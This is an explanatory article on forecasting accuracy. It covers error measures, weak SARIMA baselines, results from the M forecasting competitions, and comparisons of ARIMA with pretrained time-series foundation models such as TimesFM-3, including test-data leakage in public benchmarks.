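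In the airline test, A is about 32,000 passengers. The airline model's MASE is 0.29 and the seasonal naive forecast's is 1.33. The seasonal naive forecast scores above 1 because traffic grew by more passengers in 1960 than it had in an average year since 1949. A method with a MASE of 1.2 would therefore have beaten the seasonal naive forecast in this test, so it is clearer to compare the two methods' errors directly.

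The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) is easier to explain. It is 1.9 per cent for the airline model and 9.5 per cent for the seasonal naive forecast. Despite its name, it penalises low forecasts more than high ones. If actual sales are 10, a forecast of 9 gives an error of 10.5 per cent and a forecast of 11 gives 9.5 per cent, according to the textbook chapter *Error measures*. When actual sales are zero, any forecast above zero gives an error of 200 per cent, so sMAPE is unsuitable for products that often have no sales.

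Pinball loss scores a quantile forecast, such as the stock level that should cover demand in 95 per cent of months. For quantile q, it is

q(y − f) if y is at least f, and (1 − q)(f − y) if y is below f

With q at 0.95, a forecast 10 units too low has a loss of 9.5, and one 10 units too high has a loss of 0.5. Averaging twice this loss over evenly spaced quantiles approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the whole forecast distribution. Olivares, Wolff and colleagues calculate it this way in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025).

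Interval coverage is k/n, where k of n intervals contain the actual value. *Error measures* tests a case in which 90 of 100 intervals do so when 95 should:

(90 − 95)²/95 + (10 − 5)²/5 = 5.26

The test statistic exceeds the 5 per cent critical value of 3.84, so the intervals are probably too narrow. However, the test assumes that results are independent, and those from overlapping forecasts aren't. It also ignores the width of the intervals, so a forecaster could reach 80 per cent coverage by making four of every five intervals absurdly wide and the fifth tiny. Scoring both ends of each interval with pinball loss penalises this.

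The actual values for all nine airline forecasts fall within the 95 per cent intervals. Even if the nine were independent, correct intervals would contain all of them 63 per cent of the time, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the intervals are too wide.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error, while forecasting the mean minimises expected squared error. The difference matters when demand is skewed. Suppose that over ten months a spare part sells no units in six months, one unit in each of two months and five units in each of the other two. Its median monthly demand is 0 and its mean is 1.2.

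| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 5.20 |
| 1.2 | 1.52 | 3.76 |

A shop that chose its method by MASE would pick the forecast of zero and might never stock the part. If it used RMSSE instead, it would pick the forecast of 1.2, which is the right one for estimating total sales over a year.

A stock decision may need a forecast other than the mean or median. If running out costs $9 a unit in lost profit and a leftover unit costs $3, the best stock level is the 0.75 quantile of demand, because 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. Pinball loss with q = 0.75 weights low and high forecasts in the same 3-to-1 ratio. MASE suits decisions in which the cost is proportional to the size of the error and is the same for high and low forecasts.

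The forecasts should also match the measure, so the forecaster should add the variance correction to the airline forecasts before scoring them with RMSSE. Comparisons can be unfair if only one method is designed to forecast the statistic that minimises the measure. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that score every method by absolute error but train only the proposed one to minimise it. They also cite evidence that, in large samples, the same methods usually come out best under different measures. The choice of measure is therefore likely to matter most when the data are skewed or the methods are similarly accurate.

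### How a baseline becomes too weak

A badly set up baseline can also make a new method look good. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, August 2026) calls this the biggest problem that Bergmeir found in research on foundation models. According to its summary of *LLMs and Foundational Models* (Bergmeir, 2024), papers routinely claim to beat statistical methods that were poorly tuned, or single methods taken out of the combinations that had made them strong. The abstract of Bergmeir's 2024 talk, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, likewise argues that common but inadequate evaluation practices can hide these models' limits.

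Hyndman co-wrote the best-known automatic ARIMA software, so he is not a neutral judge. But Olivares and colleagues also conclude that studies often underreport the accuracy of statistical methods, and they work at Amazon, which publishes its own foundation models.

Several faults can weaken a SARIMA baseline:

- **The wrong seasonal period.** Software that treats monthly data as non-seasonal leaves out the yearly pattern. A random walk from July 1960 would forecast 622,000 passengers for October, when the actual figure was 461,000.
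- **No transformation.** A model of the raw airline figures has intervals that are too narrow at the end of the series, where traffic is highest and the forecasts start.
- **The same orders for every series.** SARIMA(1,1,1)(1,1,1)12 takes two differences even when a series needs none. With three years of monthly data, it estimates four coefficients and a variance from 23 values.
- **A truncated history.** Researchers may shorten every series to save time or to match a neural network's input length. If they keep only 24 months, the airline model's seasonal coefficient can't be estimated at all.
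- **Hidden fitting failures.** A program may replace a failed fit with a naive forecast without telling the user. If the fitted models have an average MASE of 0.90 and a tenth of the series get a naive forecast with a MASE of 1.50, the reported average is 0.96. Dropping the failed series instead can make the baseline look too good, because they may be the hardest to forecast.
- **No combination with exponential smoothing.** Averaging two forecasts cancels part of their errors. If the two methods' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the average has 10 per cent less error variance than either method alone.

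The choice of ARIMA model can determine which method performs best in a comparison. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (Shapiro and Panvelwala, 2026) allows for this by testing Prophet, Meta's open-source forecasting program, against automatically selected, hand-set and seasonal ARIMA models. A study that reports only one ARIMA result should at least state the model's orders, seasonal period and number of failed fits.

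The survey *Forecasting* (2020) warns more broadly that researchers may choose measures, competing methods or test data that make a new method look better. The comparison can also favour SARIMA if an analyst tunes it by hand but leaves the competing method on default settings. Goktas and colleagues address both problems by running the same automated search for every method that has settings to tune.

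### Accuracy against cost

Hyndman advises organisations to test methods on their own data, partly because many foundation models have been trained on public test data. He also advises them to weigh total cost alongside accuracy. He describes well-implemented ARIMA and exponential smoothing models, and simple combinations of them, as cheap, fast and easy to explain. Foundation models can add computing costs, delays and dependence on a vendor, and their forecasts are harder to interpret. With SARIMA, a planner can trace the airline forecast for January 1961 to three past traffic figures and three past errors.

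Foundation models can also save money. Hyndman acknowledges that they spare an organisation from building and maintaining a separate model for every series, which helps a team without a statistician. If an expert has to tune a SARIMA baseline for each product, it may cost more than a paid service. Selecting the SARIMA model automatically reduces that cost, so it is usually fairer to compare a foundation model with an automatic baseline.

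A more accurate forecast has no extra value if it leads to the same decision as a less accurate one. In an example from *Forecasting competitions*, demand is 600 units and two methods forecast 700 and 900. If the factory can build only in batches of 1,000, it builds 1,000 either way. Before paying for the more accurate method, the business can run both sets of past forecasts through its ordering rules and compare the resulting costs.

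## Accuracy against other statistical methods in forecasting competitions

Forecasting competitions have tested ARIMA models on many thousands of series. The organisers withhold the end of each series, ask entrants to forecast it, and score every entry using the same measures. The best known are the M competitions, named after their organiser, Spyros Makridakis.

| Competition | Series | Horizon | Main measure |
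|---|---|---|---|
| M (1982) | 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months | Several, including percentage errors and ranks |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003, mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly | As above | sMAPE |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000, from hourly to yearly | As above, or 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours | OWA, which combines sMAPE and MASE |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 daily series of Walmart sales | 28 days | Weighted RMSSE |

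In forecasting competitions, ARIMA has usually finished close to exponential smoothing, more often slightly behind than ahead. The results for the first three competitions include yearly series, for which the model has no seasonal terms, so they don't measure SARIMA alone.

### The 1982 competition

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods, most of which ran without human help. The Box-Jenkins method took more than an hour per series, so Allan Andersen applied it only to every ninth series, 111 in all.

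One of the simplest methods competing with Box-Jenkins was simple exponential smoothing. The organisers removed the seasonal pattern, smoothed the adjusted series, and put the pattern back into the forecasts. The table compares the two by their average rank among the 24 methods. A positive number means Box-Jenkins ranked better.

| Data | Box-Jenkins advantage in rank | Needed for significance at 1 per cent |
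|---|---|---|
| All 111 series | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Yearly | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Quarterly | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Monthly | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Firms and their divisions | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| National economy | 0.37 | 0.55 |

None of the differences is significant, so the hour of expert work produced no detectable gain in rank over an automatic method. Box-Jenkins came closest to a real advantage on yearly data, where simple smoothing does poorly because it ignores the trend. But Holt's method, which is also automatic and includes a trend, gained 2.22 places there.

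Box-Jenkins did less well on percentage errors. Makridakis and Hibon report that simple smoothing had a lower mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) than Box-Jenkins overall and at most horizons. The same was true in their 1979 study and in a second M competition, published in 1993. Even Naive 2, which repeats the latest seasonally adjusted value, did slightly better than Box-Jenkins in all three comparisons.

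### The dispute over the result

Many academics had assumed that Box-Jenkins was the best method, and an earlier comparison by Newbold and Granger had favoured it. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) contains criticism from seven outside experts and replies from most of the original researchers.

Geurts suggested that Andersen might have picked the wrong models, since two experienced analysts can choose different models from the same autocorrelations. Andersen's account of his procedure partly supports this. His software drew no plots at the first stage, the logarithm was the only transformation available to him, and he chose between logged and unlogged versions by eye. But he also reported later work in which the choice among adequate models made no difference to the results. Makridakis and Hibon cite several studies in which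 automatic Box-Jenkins programs did about as well as he had, or better. One analyst's poor choice of models is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Newbold objected that real forecasters examine and think about their data, whereas 22 of the competition's 24 methods ran mechanically. In his own earlier study, ARIMA sometimes lost badly to a smoothing method that was a special case of ARIMA, often because an outlier had led the analyst to choose the wrong model. Fildes, one of the competition's researchers, replied that most forecasting is and should be automatic. Newbold's point is fair for a firm forecasting its total revenue, and Fildes's is fair for one managing a stock of thousands of spare parts.

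Pack, a Box-Jenkins practitioner, criticised the use of a single forecast origin for each series. Carbone and Andersen tested this by moving the origin through the withheld data, keeping the fitted models fixed and forecasting one period ahead each time. They compared Box-Jenkins with AEP, an automatic method:

| One period ahead | Forecasts | Box-Jenkins MAPE | AEP MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single origin | 111 | 10.3% | 9.8% |
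| Many origins | 1,528 | 9.8% | 10.2% |

Because the figures are so close, Carbone concluded that the design had made little difference. But the ranking of the two methods reversed, on the median error as well. Testing from a single forecast origin was enough to show that the methods were similar, but not which was better.

The results also depended on the error measure. When Andersen used the geometric mean of the squared errors, which reduces the influence of a few very large errors, Box-Jenkins was slightly more accurate at short horizons. At longer horizons, the choice of forecasting method made little difference.

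The data may have favoured simple methods. *Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)*, a 1983 paper on the 111 series, found many that were very short, had obvious structural changes, or had histories that contained little information about the future. No method that relies only on past values can do well on such series. Businesses have many series like these, though, so this explanation doesn't make the result less relevant.

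### Why the more general family lost

Simple exponential smoothing is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, so an ARIMA analyst could always have chosen it. To find out why ARIMA forecasts had been less accurate, Makridakis and Hibon ran an automatic Box-Jenkins program on all 1,001 series and changed one step of the procedure at a time.

Removing the seasonal pattern before fitting the ARIMA model reduced the errors slightly at every horizon, but the gain was not statistically significant. On these series, seasonal ARIMA terms were therefore no better on average than fixed seasonal factors. Applying a log or other power transformation also helped a little, mainly at the longest horizons.

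How the trend was handled affected accuracy most. Makridakis and Hibon replaced differencing with four methods that flatten the trend or leave it out of the forecast, and all four were consistently more accurate than differencing. Suppose sales have been rising by 10 units a month. A model that continues this growth adds 120 units over the next year. If each month's growth is 90 per cent of the previous month's, the forecast rises by only about 65. Business trends often slow down or reverse, so the lower forecast tends to be safer.

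This finding applies to models with two differences, such as the airline model, which extend recent growth indefinitely. It doesn't rule out all ARIMA models, because damped-trend smoothing is equivalent to an ARIMA(1,1,2). But the software has to select that model from a short, noisy record, whereas damped smoothing flattens the trend by design. The difference matters less for forecasts one or two months ahead.

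### M3 and the Theta method

The most accurate method in the original M3 results was a new one called Theta. It adjusts the series for seasonality and fits a straight line to the history. It then doubles the departures from the line to create a second series, forecasts that series by smoothing, and averages the result with the extended line. The final forecast is almost the same as simple exponential smoothing with a trend of half the line's slope. If sales have risen by an average of 10 units a month, Theta adds 5 a month to its forecast. The equivalent ARIMA model is an ARIMA(0,1,1) whose constant is set to half the fitted slope. Theta's success therefore fits the earlier evidence that forecasts are more accurate when they extend trends cautiously.

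Hyndman later recalculated the M3 scores and added his own automatic procedures:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76 | 1.39 |
| Average of ETS and automatic ARIMA | 12.77 | 1.40 |
| ETS | 13.07 | 1.43 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 13.57 | 1.45 |

The MASE values exceed 1 partly because they are scaled by an error one season ahead, while the forecasts run up to six years ahead for yearly data and 18 months ahead for monthly data. Values above 1 don't mean that these methods were less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast.

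In the M3 competition data, automatic ARIMA's error was 1.4 per cent higher than ETS's by MASE and 3.8 per cent higher by sMAPE. ETS did better on the seasonal series and ARIMA on the annual ones. For a business with monthly data, ETS's advantage is therefore somewhat larger than the overall averages suggest.

The M3 competition included two entries from the commercial program Forecast Pro, one with a free choice of method and one with only ARIMA models. Restricting the program to ARIMA also made its forecasts less accurate, raising the sMAPE from 13.06 to 13.72 in Hyndman's recalculation.

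The choice of ARIMA software mattered even more. Another commercial program, Autobox, had three ARIMA-based entries, with sMAPEs of 13.82, 15.20 and 15.46. The gap between the worst of these and Hyndman's procedure is more than twice the gap between his procedure and Theta. Free Range Statistics' *X13-SEATS-ARIMA as an automated forecasting tool* (2015) reports unimpressive results for the US Census Bureau's program on the M3 series, despite its automatic adjustments for outliers and Easter, which were expected to help. EViews (2015) came very close to Hyndman's figures with its own ETS and automatic ARIMA routines, so his scores don't depend on one program's code.

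Hyndman produced his forecasts after the M3 outcomes were public, whereas the original entrants could not see them. He also used the M3 data to choose his package's current threshold for seasonal differencing, so the competition is a weaker test of newer versions of the package.

### Why averaging two models helps

The average of the ETS and ARIMA forecasts was more accurate than either method alone and almost as accurate as Theta. A small example shows how an average can be more accurate than both of its components, with figures in units sold and absolute errors in brackets.

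| Month | Actual | ETS | ARIMA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 100 | 108 (8) | 98 (2) | 103 (3) |
| July | 120 | 114 (6) | 130 (10) | 122 (2) |
| August | 110 | 104 (6) | 102 (8) | 103 (7) |
| Mean error | | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.0 |

In June and July one forecast is too high and the other too low, so averaging them cancels much of the error. In August both are too low, so the average's error is midway between theirs. The mean absolute error of the averaged forecast can therefore never be larger than the average of the two methods' mean absolute errors, and it is smaller if the methods miss in opposite directions in any month.

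Whether it also beats the better method depends on how similar they are. If the errors average zero, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation ρ, the error variance of the average is

(s1² + s2² + 2ρs1s2)/4

Suppose two forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 10 and 11 and a correlation of 0.8. Their simple average has an error variance of 99.25, barely below the better forecast's 100. If the second standard deviation is 13 instead, the variance of the average rises to 119, so averaging is worse than using the better forecast alone. ETS and ARIMA are good candidates for averaging because their accuracy is similar but they model the trend and season differently. For a fast-growing series such as the airline data, averaging a good ARIMA model with a seasonal naive forecast would usually be less accurate than using the ARIMA model alone.

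### M4 and the success of combinations

M4 was much larger, with 100,000 series, of which 48,000 were monthly, 24,000 quarterly and 23,000 yearly. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*, covered 61 methods, including automatic ARIMA and ETS as standards for comparison. The organisers ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA), according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*:

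OWA = ½(sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive 2 + MASE / MASE of Naive 2)

A score of 0.90 means that a method's errors were about 10 per cent lower than those of Naive 2. Automatic ARIMA, Theta and a benchmark that averaged three exponential smoothing methods all scored about 0.90, and ETS scored about 0.91. ARIMA was no longer less accurate than ETS, as it had been in M3, but it still had no advantage over much simpler methods. The winning entry, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, scored 0.82.

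Combinations made up 12 of the 17 most accurate methods, and several of them used ARIMA. The second-placed entry combined forecasts from nine standard methods, including automatic ARIMA, and weighted them according to the features of each series. Petropoulos and Svetunkov came sixth by taking the median of four forecasts, from automatic ARIMA, ETS, a version of Theta and another form of exponential smoothing. Their method needs no training on other series, so a small firm could copy it with free software.

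Complexity alone did not improve accuracy in the M4 competition. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) notes that all six purely machine-learning entries did worse than the average of three simple methods.

### M5 and daily retail sales

M5 is the competition closest to everyday business forecasting, and ARIMA did comparatively badly in it. The data cover 3,049 Walmart products in 10 stores (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). They include 30,490 product-store series and 12,350 series of totals, such as sales by department or state. Entrants had just over five years of daily history, along with prices, promotions and special events.

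The competition scored forecasts by a weighted RMSSE, which gave more weight to products with higher revenue and equal weight to each of 12 levels of aggregation. The most accurate of the organisers' 24 benchmarks was bottom-up exponential smoothing, which chose a smoothing model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals. It beat all the ARIMA benchmarks, which included bottom-up and top-down models and one with calendar variables.

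Only 7.5 per cent of the 5,507 teams beat bottom-up smoothing, but the winner's error was about 22 per cent lower than that of bottom-up smoothing (0.520 against 0.671). The winner combined machine-learning models trained on many series at once.

Several features of the data explain why the winners could beat both ARIMA and smoothing:

- **Zeros.** Many products sold nothing on most days. A series of zeros with an occasional one or two has little autocorrelation to use, and its shocks are far from normal.
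- **Prices and events.** A model based only on past sales can't anticipate a price cut, while the winning entries could use the prices.
- **Related series.** One product's history may contain only a few holidays, but thousands of products together show how holidays affect sales.
- **Two seasonal patterns.** Daily sales have weekly and yearly cycles, and a standard SARIMA model with a period of 7 covers only the first.

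These features don't explain why ARIMA also lost to exponential smoothing, which had the same handicaps. Selection error is a plausible reason, because the product series are so noisy. The scoring of totals may also have worsened ARIMA's results, because biases that are tiny for each product can add up to a large error in the total. Suppose a method's forecasts for a store's 3,049 products are each 0.05 units a day too low, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The random errors largely cancel, leaving a typical error of about 55 units in the store's total, but the biases add up to 152 units.

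### From a competition average to one series

An average difference in accuracy over thousands of series can be precisely estimated and still be a poor guide to which method will forecast any one of them better. In M3, ETS had a MASE 0.02 lower than automatic ARIMA. If the difference between the two methods varied from series to series with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.3/√3,003, or about 0.005, so the lead of ETS would be too large to attribute to chance. But if the differences were also normally distributed, ARIMA would still have been the better method for about 47 per cent of the series. The M3 result would therefore give a shop with one important series little reason to choose ETS over ARIMA.

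Results for a single series are also unstable, as Pack showed with the airline data. He used Box and Jenkins's model to forecast from seven consecutive months, June to December 1957. The mean squared error over the following 12 months was 2.4 times as high from the worst of these months as from the best, and over 24 months it was 3.8 times as high. A firm that compared ARIMA with ETS from only one of these months could easily have picked the less accurate method.

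The type of data can matter more than the overall ranking. In the 1982 competition, simple methods did relatively well on firm-level and monthly series, which tend to be noisy, while sophisticated methods did best on national economic data. M5 extends that pattern to individual products. A company's total monthly revenue is more like the data in M3 and M4, where ARIMA was close in accuracy to the other good statistical methods. M5 is the better guide for forecasting daily sales of each item.

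Competitions also leave out information that a business may have. Apart from M5, they gave entrants little beyond the past values, and few entrants could have studied each series because there were so many. An analyst who knows that a factory was closed for a month, or that a large contract ends in March, can allow for it. No competition has measured how much that knowledge improves SARIMA forecasts, so the published averages are a better guide to the accuracy of automatic forecasts for many products than to that of a carefully built model for one.

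## Accuracy against pretrained and machine-learning models

The first time-series foundation models appeared in 2023, after the M5 competition. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has about 330 million parameters, which stay fixed when it forecasts a new series. Google trained it on more than a trillion observations, including web-page views, search queries and artificial series. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how the software rescales a new series and cuts it into blocks of 32 values, so the airline series would fill four and a half blocks. Twenty network layers then combine information from all the blocks. The model outputs nine quantiles for each future month, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and the median is the point forecast. The user doesn't choose orders, estimate coefficients or supply the seasonal period.

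### Leaked test data

Forecasts are often tested on the end of a series, but a foundation model's developers may have already trained it on that data. This problem, known as leakage, makes the model look more accurate than it would be on new data. A SARIMA model is fitted only to the earlier part of the series, so its test is fair, and leakage biases the comparison in favor of the foundation model.

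*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the datasets that the developers of 22 foundation models had used. Only 6 per cent of the 401 datasets had never been in any model's training data, so a fair comparison of all 22 models could use only about 24 datasets. For example, Lag-Llama was trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used to test Chronos and TimesFM. Such overlaps are hard to find because archives rename, rescale and shorten the data. One electricity dataset appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third.

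Even a small overlap between training and test data may lower a model's measured error. GIFT-Eval compared two versions of a foundation model called Moirai, one of which had a 0.1 per cent overlap with the test data. The version with the overlap had an average percentage error 8 points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones. These figures are uncertain estimates of the overlap's effect, because the two versions' training data also differed in other ways. The results table in Meyer and colleagues' paper also repeats twelve numbers under two different traffic datasets.

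Related series can leak information too. In an experiment in Madrid, a model forecast metro ridership for part of 2024 without training on any metro data. Its mean absolute error was 248 when its training data included bus, road and train traffic for the test period, and 439 when those series stopped before the test period. Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect with share prices. Training a network on seven other stock indices through 2020 reduced its error for the S&P 500 during the COVID-19 crash by about 12 per cent on average. This advantage disappears in real use, because forecasters don't have next month's bus figures when they predict next month's metro ridership.

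Leakage also makes public leaderboards hard to interpret. GIFT-Eval, which covers 23 test datasets from seven domains, and fev-bench both include automatic ARIMA as a baseline. Google reports that TimesFM-3 is the top-ranked pretrained model on three public benchmarks. But in April 2026, Goktas and colleagues wrote that every foundation model assessed on GIFT-Eval except Moirai 2 had been trained on test data. TimesFM-3's documented training data exclude the GIFT-Eval test datasets, although Google has not documented the artificial series used in training. A low rank for automatic ARIMA on these leaderboards is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare on a firm's own sales.

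Goktas and colleagues collected new datasets for TempusBench to avoid leakage, and ARIMA still came 36th of 53 methods on tasks with a single series. Measured by MASE, it won 42 per cent of its comparisons with other methods, while the leading foundation model, TiRex, won 75 per cent. Known leakage doesn't explain this evidence against ARIMA. However, Theta, the method that won M3, came 52nd and did worse than the seasonal naive forecast, so Goktas and colleagues may have set up some of the classical methods badly.

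### A test on simulated series

Series generated during an experiment can't be in any model's training data. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, 200 for each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations). They forecast the next 12 values with TimesFM-3 and several classical methods, including automatic ARIMA in StatsForecast. They gave the classical methods the correct seasonal period, as an analyst who knows the data are monthly would, but gave TimesFM-3 only the numbers.

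The researchers fixed the processes, methods and tests before making any forecasts, which makes it harder to choose a design that favours one side. The evidence that they did so is a little weak, because the protocol's first outside timestamp is later than the forecasts. TimesFM-3 may also have an advantage because it was trained on artificial series of similar types, although not on these particular series.

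The table gives the mean MASE for the shortest and longest series. The scale differs between processes, so figures are comparable only within a row and at the same series length.

| Process | ARIMA, 24 values | TimesFM-3, 24 values | ARIMA, 200 values | TimesFM-3, 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| One AR and one MA term | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with a trend | 5.28 | 4.66 | 4.20 | 4.30 |
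| SARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)12 | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 1.57 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Sudden change in level | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Growth that levels off | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Sporadic demand | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| AR(1) with changing variance | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

ARIMA was significantly more accurate in 9 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and TimesFM-3 in 11. In the other 16, the difference was not significant, but the test was unlikely to detect one smaller than about 6 per cent. TimesFM-3 beat the other classical methods much more often. Against the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA, it was more accurate in 27 of the 30 significant comparisons.

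An ARIMA process generated the data in the first four rows, yet automatic ARIMA often did no better there than TimesFM-3, partly because it had to choose the orders. Ebrahim and colleagues also fitted ARIMA models with the correct orders, so that the software estimated only the coefficients. For an AR(1) with 24 observations, this reduced the MASE from 1.49 to 1.35, which is better than TimesFM-3's 1.42. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes at that length, errors were 10 to 14 per cent larger with automatic selection than with the correct orders. ARIMA with the correct orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 cases. A forecaster with real data doesn't know the correct orders, but these results suggest that a narrower search may help when the history is short.

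### Two seasonal cycles against four

The seasonal processes gave the largest differences, and the length of the history determined which method did better. These are the results for the SARIMA process:

| Observations | Seasonal cycles | ARIMA | TimesFM-3 | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2.28 | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| 48 | 4 | 1.01 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| 96 | 8 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 16.7 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.05 |

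With two cycles of data, too few to estimate seasonal terms, automatic ARIMA chose a non-seasonal model for all 200 series. Its error was more than twice that of the seasonal naive forecast. The R version of the procedure failed in the same way, with a MASE of 2.87.

With four or more cycles, ARIMA's error was 21 to 24 per cent lower than TimesFM-3's. It was also 4 to 12 per cent lower on the seasonal smoothing process. On the SARIMA data, TimesFM-3 was less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast. Having to infer the seasonal period from the numbers may partly explain this, although TimesFM-3's errors rose in seven of eight cases when the researchers supplied the time of year as an extra input.

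Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment with coefficients drawn at random for each series, and ARIMA kept a similar lead on the SARIMA process with four or more cycles. When about 3 per cent of past values contained large errors, that lead shrank to 15 and 5 per cent at two of the three longer lengths and disappeared at the third. Cleaning the data before fitting therefore matters more for ARIMA than these averages suggest.

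TimesFM-3 was a safer choice than ARIMA when nobody could check each series. Its mean error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for the same process and length, while ARIMA's was up to 2.22 times. If seasonal series with only two cycles are excluded, ARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62. Most of ARIMA's disadvantage therefore comes from its failure on those series, which a simple rule could prevent, such as using the seasonal naive forecast for them.

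Other foundation models were less reliable. Chronos-2 had a worst ratio of 2.75 and TiRex 2.24, both above ARIMA's 2.22 in the same comparison. Neither clearly beat ARIMA in the significance tests, where Chronos-2 won ten comparisons and lost ten, and TiRex won nine and lost twelve. A firm can't assume that a result for TimesFM-3 applies to the foundation model its software vendor offers.

### Level shifts, sporadic demand and long horizons

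In the level-shift process, the series jumped by ten times the standard deviation of its noise, 70 per cent of the way through the history. Both methods adapted, and TimesFM-3 was at most about 11 per cent more accurate. They differed more in their prediction intervals. The jump leaves ARIMA with one very large residual, which inflates its estimate of the shock variance. One residual ten times the usual size among 96 doubles the average squared residual and makes the intervals about 40 per cent wider. ARIMA's 80 per cent intervals contained the actual value 99 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for TimesFM-3, whose intervals were about half as wide as those of the classical methods.

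Averaged over all the processes, the 80 per cent intervals contained the actual value 81 per cent of the time for TimesFM-3 and 79 per cent for ARIMA. Coverage was further from 80 per cent on some individual processes. On the SARIMA process, it was 76 per cent for ARIMA and 85 per cent for TimesFM-3, and on the trending ARIMA process it was about 70 per cent for both. TimesFM-3 doesn't produce quantiles beyond the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a shop can't use its output to read off the stock level that would be sufficient in 95 per cent of months.

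The sporadic-demand results show how much an apparent advantage can depend on the error measure. Each period had a 30 per cent chance of a sale. TimesFM-3's MASE was 22 to 26 per cent lower than ARIMA's, but a forecast of zero for every period scored better still:

| Method | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in every period | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
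| TimesFM-3, mean of its quantiles | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.76 |
| Historical average | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 0.77 |

MASE tends to be lowest for forecasts near the median, which is close to zero here. When the researchers used the mean of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles as the forecast, its RMSSE was about the same as ARIMA's. Neither method improved on the historical average. Demand in this process was independent from one period to the next, so past values contained no useful pattern beyond their average, though real spare-parts demand may contain such patterns.

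ARIMA's normal forecast distribution is a handicap for setting stock levels, because it gives some probability to negative sales. ARIMA's pinball loss was 0.34 to 0.38, compared with 0.29 to 0.33 for TimesFM-3. The quantiles of past sales, which a spreadsheet can calculate, did slightly better than both, at 0.28 to 0.31.

The main experiment stopped at 12 steps. In a later check, Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 48 steps, or four years of monthly data, and found that the more reliable method depended on the horizon. TimesFM-3 still had the smaller worst ratio in the second year (1.39 against 1.60 for ARIMA), but ARIMA had the smaller one in the third and fourth years (1.41 against 1.80). Those ratios exclude the process in which growth levels off, where TimesFM-3 failed badly on the longest series. The series had already settled near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the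 last step. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. The researchers could not establish the cause. The failure matters little for a shop ordering two months ahead, but a planner should compare any multi-year forecast with the current level.

### Results on real series

Simulated series are cleaner than business data, so Ebrahim and colleagues also drew 1,000 monthly series from M4, each with at least ten years of history. They forecast the official 18-month test period, first from the full history and then from only the most recent months. The table shows the mean MASE.

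| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With the full history, ARIMA's error was only 1 per cent higher than TimesFM-3's, and averaging ARIMA with two other classical methods removed the gap. With 24 months, ARIMA's error was 12 per cent higher, which agrees with the simulations on short histories. But the seasonal naive forecast, which was the best choice for the simulated SARIMA series with two cycles, was the worst method here at every history length. The M4 series tend to have strong trends, which the seasonal naive forecast ignores because it repeats last year's values. Replacing ARIMA with the seasonal naive forecast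 on short histories therefore suits strongly seasonal series without much trend.

ARIMA's 21 to 24 per cent lead on simulated SARIMA data also disappeared. Few real series follow a SARIMA process exactly, and leakage may have helped the foundation models, since M4 is one of the most widely used public datasets. Four of the original M4 entries still beat every foundation model in the test. The best of them, a combination of nine methods that came second in M4, had a MASE of 0.889. A firm that can train such a combination on its own series may not need a foundation model to improve on ARIMA.

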